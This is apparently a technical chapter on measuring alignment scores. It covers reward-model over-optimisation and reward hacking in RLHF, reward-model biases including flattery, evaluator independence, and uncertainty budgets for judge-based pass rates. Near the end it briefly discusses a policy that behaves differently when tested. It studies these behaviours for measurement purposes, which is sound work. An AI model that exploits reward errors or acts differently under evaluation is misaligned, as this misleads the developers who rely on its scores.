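More disclosure would fix all of these cases, but it can't help when the instrument is no longer available. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but the platform withdrew that version during the study. Unless the provider keeps the weights and is willing to run them, nobody can repeat a score from that judge, however carefully its users recorded their settings.

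## Scoring a policy with the reward it was trained on

A reward model can be unsuitable for scoring a policy trained on it, even if its scores are perfectly repeatable. RLHF makes a policy's high-scoring responses more likely, including those that score highly only because of the reward model's errors.

A calibration helps only if the relation it established between scores and human labels still holds for new responses. Training can break that relation because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise scores, and because a policy that keeps changing eventually writes responses unlike any that people labelled for the calibration.

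### How selection collects errors

Suppose each response has a true score X and the reward model gives it a score of X + Z, where Z is a random error. X and Z are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer who checks the reward model on ordinary responses will find that its errors average zero.

Suppose the policy writes n responses to each prompt and only the one with the highest reward is kept. Its reward may be high because the response is good or because the error happens to raise its score. Since X and Z vary equally, each contributes half of the reward on average.

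| Responses per prompt (n) | Winner's average reward | Winner's average true score | Winner's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Selection does improve the responses, which is why RLHF works at all, but the reward overstates the improvement by a factor of two. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both means are zero,

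expected true score = reward × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the error's standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, 80% of the reward would be real.

Only some calibrations remain correct after this selection. A developer who fitted a curve predicting human labels from rewards would halve every reward, which is correct here because the selection used only the reward. A developer who had measured only the average error on ordinary responses would subtract zero and report 2.50. Modelling how rewards depend on true scores and then inverting the relation would also give 2.50, although this is the better method for a noisy judge when policies differ for other reasons.

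Errors can be more visible with pass/fail verdicts. For example, a judge might pass 90% of good responses and fail 70% of bad ones, while half of a policy's responses are good. If the developer keeps sampling until the judge passes a response, the pass rate is 100%, but only 75% of the passed responses are good. The sensitivity-specificity correction estimates that share at 117%. The judge hasn't changed, but its specificity on these responses is zero because the only bad ones left are those it passed by mistake.

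Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's weights, but it has much the same effect as an idealised version of RLHF, which multiplies the starting policy's probability of each response by a factor that grows with the reward.

### When more reward means lower quality

In the example, the true score keeps rising however many responses the policy writes. Gao and colleagues tested whether this holds for real reward models. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

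The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. This is over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues plotted it against the KL divergence, a measure of how far a policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. It is zero for an unchanged policy. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in gold score, the curves are

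best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1.2 and β is 0.4 for best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at 0.9 when d is 1.5, which corresponds to about 25 responses per prompt. It falls to zero when d is 3, at about 22,000 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful under more optimization. A larger policy started out better but reached its peak at almost the same distance.

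Random error of the kind in the table can't explain a fall in the true score, since it only makes that score rise more slowly than the reward. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to responses that have moved outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this stops helping. This is worse for calibration than random error, because a curve fitted to the earlier responses includes no data on the new ones.

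The gold standard in these experiments was a reward model from the same family as the proxies. If it shared errors with them, the comparison would have understated the over-optimisation.

The problem also occurs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same hump-shaped curves for three such methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. When the policy was allowed to move far from its starting point, its win rate peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

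More preference data raises the achievable gold score, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only 40%. The experiments selected from responses that a fixed policy had already written, so they do not show whether the law holds when the policy itself is trained.

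In their 2026 experiments on story writing, Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter judge on Reddit votes and used it as the gold standard to label data for smaller judges. They then trained each policy on a smaller judge's verdicts. Across eight matched settings, policies lost an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of training if their judges gave only a verdict, and 130 if the judges reasoned first. One policy fell from 803 to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with the same kind of judge that had not been fine-tuned.

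### Does benchmark accuracy certify a reward model?

Choosing a reward model with high benchmark accuracy may avoid these problems, depending on how hard the developer optimises against it.

*RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by using each to choose the best of 16 responses from a fixed policy. Benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the chosen responses at 0.87. Picking from 16 responses is mild selection, and every candidate still comes from the original policy, so it makes sense that accuracy on ordinary responses predicts the quality of the chosen ones well.

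The results were different when 17 of the reward models were used to train policies with PPO. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as the reward model came from the same line of models as the policy and its training prompts matched those used in PPO. If either condition was not met, results dropped sharply. Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to help. *RewardBench 2* therefore advises developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

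Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a starker case. They compared two judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict, and the judges' accuracies were almost identical:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |

Each judge then supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of science, coding, instruction following and general ability, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

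Lai and colleagues think the judges' reasons explain the difference. Suppose two replies are written to someone whose presentation went badly. A judge may correctly prefer the kinder one, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to write bullet points instead of becoming kinder. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons. On HelpSteer3, the reasons for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts didn't match the reference reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

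They also propose a stricter score, which counts a verdict only if the reasons match too. Across the judges they tested, this score correlated with the quality of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. The contrast is probably less general than it looks. For the six judges whose policies have full published results, the correlations on HelpSteer3 work out at 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for accuracy, so most of the gap seems to come from RRM-32B. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons, so the stricter score partly measures agreement with Gemini. Still, one collapse is enough to show that accuracy doesn't establish that a reward model is fit for RLHF.

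Raychev and colleagues found that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. Their reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size, yet the policies they trained peaked lower in seven of eight settings. A judge saved five-sixths of the way through its training, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than the finished version, which had 82.3% accuracy.

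Accuracy counts every error equally, but errors do not all have the same effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some reward errors slow or reverse progress, some barely matter and some help. A rare error that the policy can easily learn to trigger may do more damage than many errors on responses it would never write. A certificate based on accuracy might therefore cover best-of-16 selection from a policy like the one in the benchmark, but it would provide little information about what happens after thousands of steps of RLHF.

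### Is a second reward model independent?

The obvious remedy is to train on one reward model and evaluate with another. This works to the extent that the two make different errors.

Go back to the best of 16 responses, where the first reward model reports 2.50 and the true score is 1.25. Suppose a second reward model's errors are just as large, and half of their variance is common to both models. On average, the second model will report

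2.50 × (Var(X) + shared error variance) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) = 2.50 × 1.5 / 2 = 1.87

The second model would give the correct score of 1.25 if the two models shared no error, and 2.50 again if their errors were identical. The score of 1.87 is misleading because the developer sees a drop and concludes that the second model has exposed the over-optimisation, without noticing that about half of the overestimate remains.

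Reward models trained on the same preference data can learn the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same data, and with a general language model that was not. The general model's evaluations showed more over-optimisation, with win rates falling as policies moved further from where they started.

A shared base model causes the same problem. The experiment with 25 retrained models showed that reward models from the same pretraining run overrate the responses that the others score highest. An earlier team had trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, then used one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this design probably understated the problem, because the base models had the same pretraining data.

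Separate pretraining runs aren't always enough either. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% with three of five separately pretrained reward models, and with all five combined. The annotators can't have directly taught the reward models to favour lists, since lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. In summarisation, training with the combined reward models doubled the length of the summaries.

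The gold judge used by Raychev and colleagues has both weaknesses, since it belongs to the same model family as the smaller judges and supplied their labels. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line, which human readers would probably mark down. As a check, they had another judge compare stories from policies trained by verdict-only and reasoning judges. The verdict-only stories won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to show which were better, and the new judge was also from the Qwen3 family.

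A reasonable minimum for independence would be a different base model and different preference data, preferably from different annotators. The evaluator should also play no part in choosing which checkpoint to release, because picking the highest-scoring of 40 checkpoints also selects for the evaluator's errors. Using a different base model conflicts with the advice in *RewardBench 2* to train with a reward model from the policy's own line, so a developer who follows both will have to maintain two reward models. Even then, only human labels on the trained policy's responses can show how much error the two models still share.

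### What the other remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to collect fresh human labels on the trained policy's responses, but doing this for every new policy cancels much of the saving from using a reward model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that frequent audits curb a policy's exploitation of its reward model, so a single check at the end of training may come too late.

People also make errors that a policy can exploit. Gao and colleagues recall a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The same kind of rater would have labelled this a success. That label is correct if the score is meant to measure what people prefer, but if it is meant to measure whether the robot holds the ball, new labels from such raters won't fix the score.

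The developer can also retrain the reward model with fresh labels and continue training the policy against it. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. The gain comes from keeping the reward model's training data close to the policy's current outputs, and retraining in this way does not reduce random error.

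Retraining a reward model can also reinforce its errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that this can happen when the policy mostly writes responses that the current reward model overrates, because those responses shape the next model's training data. In the paper's small-scale tests, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people want. The paper proposes penalising the policy for responses that would push the next reward model in its favour. The penalty prevented the collapse in experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, but nobody appears to have shown that it works at the scale of commercial models. Every retrained reward model also needs its own calibration and a link to the previous round's scale.

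Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, reduce errors that the members don't share. In the summarisation experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, selecting with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average. Five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and five from separate runs to 90%. Pretraining five models is expensive for an improvement of under 5 points, and the lists and long summaries remained. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about judges, that members with correlated errors add votes but not much information.

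The last remedy is to limit how far the policy may move, usually with the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted much like stopping early, since it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. The limit can also prevent the policy from improving. When Raychev and colleagues varied its strength, the policy's peak gold rating was 357 under the tightest setting and 1,122 under the loosest. A developer who cautiously chose the tightest setting would have given up most of the gain to avoid a decline that hadn't begun within that range.

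Aouad and colleagues suggest limiting KL divergence in proportion to log M, where M is the amount of preference data. A developer could also use distance to define the range of a calibration. People would label responses from policies at several distances from the starting policy, and the developer would publish the greatest distance at which the correction still worked. That figure would apply to only one training method, because reinforcement learning moves a policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling does for the same gain. It also wouldn't guarantee safety within the range. Gao and colleagues warn that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially while barely changing the KL divergence.

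## Calculating the uncertainty of an alignment score

A developer deciding how far to trust a pass rate of 80% needs one figure that combines the uncertainty from the judge's errors, from the scatter in its verdicts and from the small number of labels used to calibrate it. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, a review of work at the UK's national metrology institute, Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) call a measurement without a stated uncertainty incomplete. Most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed do not meet that standard.

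### From several doubts to one number

Physical laboratories once lacked a common method for calculating uncertainty too. In the late 1970s the International Bureau of Weights and Measures surveyed national laboratories, and almost all of the 21 that replied wanted a shared procedure but did not agree on one. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) describes the procedure that eventually emerged. Metrologists call this document the GUM, after its subtitle, *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*.

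The method starts with a measurement model, an equation that gives the result in terms of every input that matters. For a pass/fail judge, the model is the sensitivity-specificity correction, whose inputs are the observed pass rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Each input needs a standard uncertainty, its uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation.

JCGM allows two ways of evaluating a standard uncertainty. A Type A evaluation applies statistics to repeated observations. If a judge passes 90 of 100 good responses, its sensitivity is 0.90 with a standard uncertainty of √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 0.03. A Type B evaluation uses any other knowledge, such as a certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience. Suppose a developer has seen several updates to a judge and believes that the next one will move the score by at most 3.5 points either way. If every value in that range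 is equally plausible, dividing 3.5 by √3 gives a standard uncertainty of 2 points.

Type A and Type B uncertainties enter the calculation in the same way. JCGM notes that a Type B evaluation can be as reliable as a Type A evaluation based on few observations. A standard deviation estimated from ten readings, for example, is itself uncertain by about 24%.

The propagation formula then combines the inputs:

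u² = Σ (cᵢuᵢ)² + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼuᵢuⱼrᵢⱼ

In this formula, uᵢ is the standard uncertainty of input i, and the multiplier cᵢ is how much the result changes when that input changes by one unit. (The GUM calls the multipliers "sensitivity coefficients", which are unrelated to a judge's sensitivity.) The second sum covers every pair of inputs, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between inputs i and j. If all the inputs are independent, the second sum is zero.

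Leaving out the correlations can seriously understate the uncertainty. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors that a technician calibrates against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, and then connects in series. If the ten errors were independent, the uncertainty of the total would be 0.32 ohms. But an error in the standard shifts all ten calibrated values in the same direction, so the correct figure is 1 ohm. A developer faces the same problem when averaging pass rates over ten topics that were all corrected with the same estimates of sensitivity and specificity, because errors in those estimates don't average out.

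The last step is to multiply the combined standard uncertainty by a coverage factor k, usually 2 or 3, to get the expanded uncertainty. With k = 2, the interval of the score plus or minus the expanded uncertainty covers about 95% of the plausible values if their distribution is roughly normal. The report must state k so that anyone who uses the result in a further measurement can divide the expanded uncertainty by k to recover the standard uncertainty.

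### A budget for an observed 80%

Suppose the judge passes 800 of 1,000 responses. For the calibration, people labelled 100 responses good and 100 bad, and the judge passes 90 of the good ones and fails 70 of the bad ones. As before, the corrected pass rate is 0.50/0.60, or 83%.

A developer who considers only the choice of 1,000 responses would calculate √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 0.013, and report 80% give or take 2.5 points. That interval does not even contain the corrected value. Lee and colleagues derive a variance formula for the corrected rate that includes the doubt about the judge's error rates. The first three rows of this budget follow from it, and the fourth is an illustrative allowance for changes in the judge:

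| Source | Standard uncertainty | Multiplier | Contribution to the result | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of 1,000 responses | 0.013 | 1.67 | 0.021 | 16% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 labels | 0.030 | 1.39 | 0.042 | 63% |
| Specificity, from 100 labels | 0.046 | 0.28 | 0.013 | 6% |
| Judge's version or training seed | 0.020 | 1 | 0.020 | 15% |
| Combined | | | 0.052 | 100% |

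The first three contributions combine to 0.048, nearly four times the figure from sampling alone, and the fourth raises this to 0.052. Doubling 0.052 gives an expanded uncertainty of about 0.10, so the developer should report 83% ± 10 points (k = 2).

Specificity is the less certain of the two error rates, but it affects the score much less because only a sixth of the responses are bad. The correction also increases the sampling uncertainty from 0.013 to 0.021 because it divides the observed rate by 0.6.

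The fourth row covers only changes that shift the whole score, such as updating the judge or retraining it with another seed. If the judge samples its words at random and some verdicts flip independently from run to run, the first row already includes that scatter. Including it in the fourth row as well would count the same effect twice, which JCGM warns against.

The propagation formula treats the model as a straight line near the estimates. This is accurate enough here because the curvature shifts the result by only about 0.1 points. The formula would fail for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, because the correction would divide by 0.1. With an uncertainty of about 0.07, that divisor could easily be zero. For such cases, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), an introduction to the current set of guides, points to a Monte Carlo method.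 A computer draws values for every input thousands of times, calculates the result each time and reports the spread.

Lee and colleagues also adjust their interval for small samples by adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. Without the fourth row, their 95% interval for this example runs from 75% to 94%, compared with 74% to 93% from the simple calculation.

### Which extra labels would help

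The budget also shows where more work would pay off:

| Change | Combined standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2 points |
| 100 more labelled bad responses | 5.2 points |
| The same 200 labels, but 140 good and 60 bad | 4.9 points |
| 9,000 more responses for the judge to score | 4.8 points |
| 100 more labelled good responses | 4.3 points |

Labels on good responses reduce the uncertainty most because they improve the estimate of sensitivity, the largest source of uncertainty. They are also easier to obtain, since about five in six of this policy's responses are good, and labelling 120 responses at random should produce about 100 of them. Using the judge to score ten times as many responses reduces the uncertainty less than adding these 100 labels, although judge verdicts are much cheaper.

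Even the lowest of these figures is well above the 2.6 points that the developer would get from 200 labels on the policy's own responses without a judge, so this calibration is worthwhile only if the developer reuses it.

### Comparing two policies

Suppose the same judge passes 74% of a second policy's responses to the same prompts. The corrected rates are 83% and 73%. Leaving aside the allowance for judge updates, each rate has a standard uncertainty of about 0.048. If we treated the two rates as independent, their difference of 0.10 would have a standard uncertainty of 0.068 and could easily be due to chance.

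The two policies' corrected rates aren't independent, because both depend on the same estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the sensitivity estimate is too low, both corrected rates are too high, and most of the error cancels in the difference. Including the correlation reduces the standard uncertainty of the difference to 0.033, so the difference is about three times its standard uncertainty. The allowance for the judge's version may also largely cancel if the same version scored both policies. This analysis assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both policies, which may not be true if it favours one policy's style.

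Using the same prompts brings a further gain. If A and B are the two policies' results on a prompt,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

When both policies tend to fail on the same prompts, the covariance is positive, which reduces the uncertainty of the difference between their scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the size of this effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems and their margins of error are calculated separately, their scores must differ by at least 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

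Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that a paired difference is usually about as uncertain as a single model's score. By that rule, the uncertainty of the 10-point difference would fall from 0.033 to about 0.023. But the data came from tests of correctness, so the rule may not hold for judges' verdicts on harmlessness or tone.

Related prompts increase the uncertainty. Suppose the 1,000 prompts consist of 200 situations, each in five wordings, and verdicts within a situation have a correlation of 0.5. The sampling variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the first entry in the budget rises from 0.013 to 0.022. Evan Miller described a correction for such clusters in 2024. Wang notes that it could have a large effect but leaves it out of the analysis.

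### More questions or more repeats

Whether a developer should add prompts or repeat the old ones depends on where the variation comes from. Wang splits it into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part, data noise, exists because some questions are harder than others, so a different sample of questions would give a different average. The second part, prediction noise, exists because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Repeating the questions reduces only prediction noise. A model that always gives the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions has no prediction noise, but its score of 52 is still not clearly better than another model's 50.

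Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise, so averaging several answers per problem would make small differences much easier to detect.

Running a test five times and taking the standard deviation of the five averages gives only a crude estimate of prediction noise. In Wang's example with 100 questions, an estimate based on the scatter within each question had a variance about 500 times smaller. The per-question method doesn't work for a new training seed or judge version, which can shift the scores on many items together, so the developer has to compare whole scores for that row of the uncertainty budget.

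Repeating a judge's grading also has limits. *The Coin Flip Judge?* attributes 55.3% of the variance in single-response scores to differences between questions and 44.7% to inconsistency within a question. If those shares held for a developer's test, unlimited repeats would reduce the standard uncertainty of the average by only about a quarter, whereas adding new questions would reduce the uncertainty from both sources.

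The right calculation also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that the set might have included. The usual calculation, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. These intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the choice of questions adds no uncertainty when the questions are fixed.

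The first row of the budget assumes the developer wants to generalise to similar prompts. If the score describes only the 1,000 published prompts, that row shrinks, and it falls to zero if the policy and judge always give the same outputs. Two models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy, so a report that doesn't specify the type of accuracy can mislead readers.

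Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). In its simplest form,

log odds of a correct answer = model's ability + question's easiness

The model treats the easiness values as draws from a common distribution, so the results on each question help to estimate the easiness of the others. Keller and colleagues tested the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, covering science questions, reasoning tasks and knowledge in several languages. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, GLMMs and simple averages gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the GLMMs' intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, though the method offers some ways to check them.

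A GLMM can also show that two similar scores vary for different reasons. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one with questions about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Models were more consistent when they repeated a table question than when they repeated an argument question, but their results varied more across the table questions. An evaluator who wanted a more precise average would therefore gain relatively more from adding new questions to the table task and from repeating questions in the argument task.

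These benchmarks have correct answers, whereas a judge adds errors of its own. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) extends the idea by splitting the log odds of a judge's verdict into the preference between two options, a judge effect, an effect of the testing condition and a remainder. To assess one judge's verdict, it infers the preference from the other judges. This would reveal an unusually biased judge, but a bias shared by all the judges would look like a real preference.

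### Errors that more items do not reduce

Adding prompts makes a score more precise but does not correct for a judge that is too lenient. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point by treating the judge as a separate source of variance. If different judges' average scores for a policy have a standard deviation of 3 points, one judge's score has an uncertainty of at least 3 points as an estimate of the average across judges, even with a million prompts.

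*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) distinguishes sources of uncertainty that are randomly sampled from those the developer chooses. Items, repeats and minor rewordings of the prompt are random samples, so their contributions to the uncertainty shrink as the developer adds more of them. The temperature, judge model and scoring method are choices, and their effects shrink only if the developer repeats the evaluation with other choices. Otherwise, Messing recommends reporting how much the score depends on them, for example "83% with this judge and 79% with that one".

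*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, found that "replication sharpens a biased estimate." Nine of the twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 from a single run, and the other three needed two. Yet their scores were wrong, and the direction of error differed between judges. Changing the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved none of the 11 judges tested by more than 9 points on a scale of 1,000.

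Reward models have persistent biases too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2. In the length test, each model scored an incorrect answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct answer that was either concise or padded to about 480 words. Padding should not affect how often the model prefers the correct answer. An older model favoured padded answers, but several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. A developer therefore can't reuse a length correction from another reward model, because it may have the wrong sign.

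The other tests found these problems:

- **Hedging.** Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average.
- **Position.** Results changed by 2% to 28% depending on where the correct option stood in a list.
- **Flattery.** When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise answer, the model preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.
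- **Style.** Rewards were correlated with how typical a response was of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

The style result is relevant to self-preference in judges. Fein and colleagues did not test judge models, but they warn that a reward model that favours the style of a policy's base model may inflate that policy's rewards. A weak average correlation does not rule out inflated scores for a policy from the favoured family.

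### When to correct and when to widen the interval

JCGM says to correct every known significant systematic effect and include the correction's uncertainty in the uncertainty budget. Suppose labels show that a judge's bias toward long answers has raised a policy's pass rate by 4 points, with a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points. The developer should subtract the 4 points and add a row of 1.5 points to the budget. JCGM advises against leaving the score uncorrected and widening the interval by 4 points instead.

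If the developer doesn't know which way an effect goes, the correction is zero. For example, if self-preference might move a score by up to 3 points either way, the developer only adds a Type B row of 1.7 points. When it is impractical to correct a known effect separately for every policy, JCGM permits a single average correction, with the spread of the individual corrections as an added uncertainty. If the length effect ranges evenly from 0 to 4 points across policies, the developer can subtract 2 from every score and add a row of 1.2 points, plus the uncertainty of the corrections themselves.

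Before correcting for response length, the developer has to check whether the calibration already includes its effect. If people labelled a random sample of this policy's responses, the judge's sensitivity and specificity on that sample reflect the responses' typical length and style, so a separate length correction would count the effect twice. If the labelled responses came from other policies, the correction may still be needed.

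Good design can also turn a systematic effect into a random one. If the new policy's response always comes first, a judge's bias towards the first position shifts the win rate, and adding prompts does not reduce the shift. If the developer randomises the order for each prompt, the effect of this bias averages out as the number of prompts grows.

Some biases can be reduced by editing the reward model's activations. Fein and colleagues took the average difference between the activations for long and short answers, then removed the component in that direction from every new activation. In the older reward model, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while mean accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar changes reduced the bias against hedging in all five models and position bias in three. In JCGM's terms, these changes are adjustments,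 so the altered reward model would need a new calibration.

The same method did not fix flattery. Reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. Until someone finds a better correction, a developer can use labelled responses to measure how much flattery affects the score, then correct the final score. If there are too few labels, the developer can include the effect in the score's uncertainty instead.

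### What a budget cannot include

An uncertainty budget lists only the sources of uncertainty that somebody has identified. JCGM acknowledges that an unrecognised systematic effect cannot be included in the calculation, although it still contributes to the error. Its measures of uncertainty also don't cover blunders, such as a program that silently drops a tenth of the responses.

The uncertainty budget also doesn't cover a badly chosen quantity. If the definition is vague, the developer can add a row for definitional uncertainty, but a precise definition can still be the wrong one. If the criterion for "harmless" ignores bad medical advice, for example, the result of 83% ± 10 points may be a sound measurement of compliance with that criterion, but a reader who cares about medical advice couldn't tell from the budget that the criterion leaves it out.

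Unknown failure modes cause a similar problem. A policy might give dangerous instructions only in a language that appears in none of the 1,000 prompts. JCGM lists unrepresentative samples as a source of uncertainty, but a developer can't estimate the size of the effect without some idea of what the sample lacks.

A policy that behaves differently when tested is even harder to account for, because its behaviour elsewhere cannot be bounded from its test results. A developer could treat every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible in use, but this would add a row to the uncertainty budget with a standard uncertainty of 29 points, so large that the other rows would barely affect the total. Justifying a smaller figure, such as 5 points, would require evidence that cannot come from the test. It is more honest to restrict the result to the test conditions. JCGM also warns against confusing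 a measurement's uncertainty with a safety limit, so a regulator who wants a margin for hidden misbehaviour should set it separately.

Leaving out an important source of uncertainty makes the interval too narrow and, according to JCGM's 2023 introduction, can break a traceability chain. Developers can sometimes discover the omission by measuring the same quantity in another way. Suppose people label a fresh random sample of 200 responses to the same kinds of prompts and pass 65% of them, compared with 83% in the budget. The 18-point gap is nearly three times the combined standard uncertainty of the two results, which is about 6 points. In that situation, the GUM says to revise the measurement model.

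## What a report should state and who would check it

A reader given a score of 83% ± 10 points still has to trust that the developer calculated it properly. Several groups have proposed what evaluators should publish so that outsiders can check it. These proposals would make scores much easier to repeat, but most contain little about what the score is compared with.

### Proposed rules for reporting

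The best-known government proposal is NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automatically scored benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft on 30 January 2026, describes three stages of evaluation, which are choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version, since its AI centre's list of updates did not include one in early December.

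The draft already draws on metrology. Its statistical advice uses a NIST guide to measurement uncertainty, and it names two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that this is not enough. The Princeton researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They point out that an agent with a 70% success rate might always fail the same tasks, which a developer could then fix, or might fail unpredictably on any of them, and that the average is the same in both cases. They want NIST to require repeated runs and tests with reworded prompts, whereas the draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

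The Princeton study found errors in the reference used for scoring. Some tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, have wrong answer keys, so an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. When the researchers removed those tasks, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures. Repeating the runs would not have exposed these errors.

A description of the method can also omit how the scoring code handles failures. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating AI agents to see what happens when an answer is unreadable, a judge crashes or a run breaks off. None of the repositories reports the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. Of the 51 entries (one repository counts twice because it handles failures in two ways), 31 drop failures without a visible count,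 11 include them in the score and 9 log them elsewhere.

The audit also found 37 cases in which two codebases give different values for the same output, run or evaluation. An older model, LLaMA-65B, scores 63.7% on the knowledge test MMLU with one group's code and 48.8% with another's. Judge verdicts and rewards also differ between codebases. OpenAI's evaluation library converts some invalid verdicts into fixed scores, while another library reports an error. In training, one library gives a reward of zero when the reward function crashes, while another records a missing value. Masters and colleagues collected these cases from documentation, code changes and public discussions, so the list shows that the differences can be large but not how common they are.

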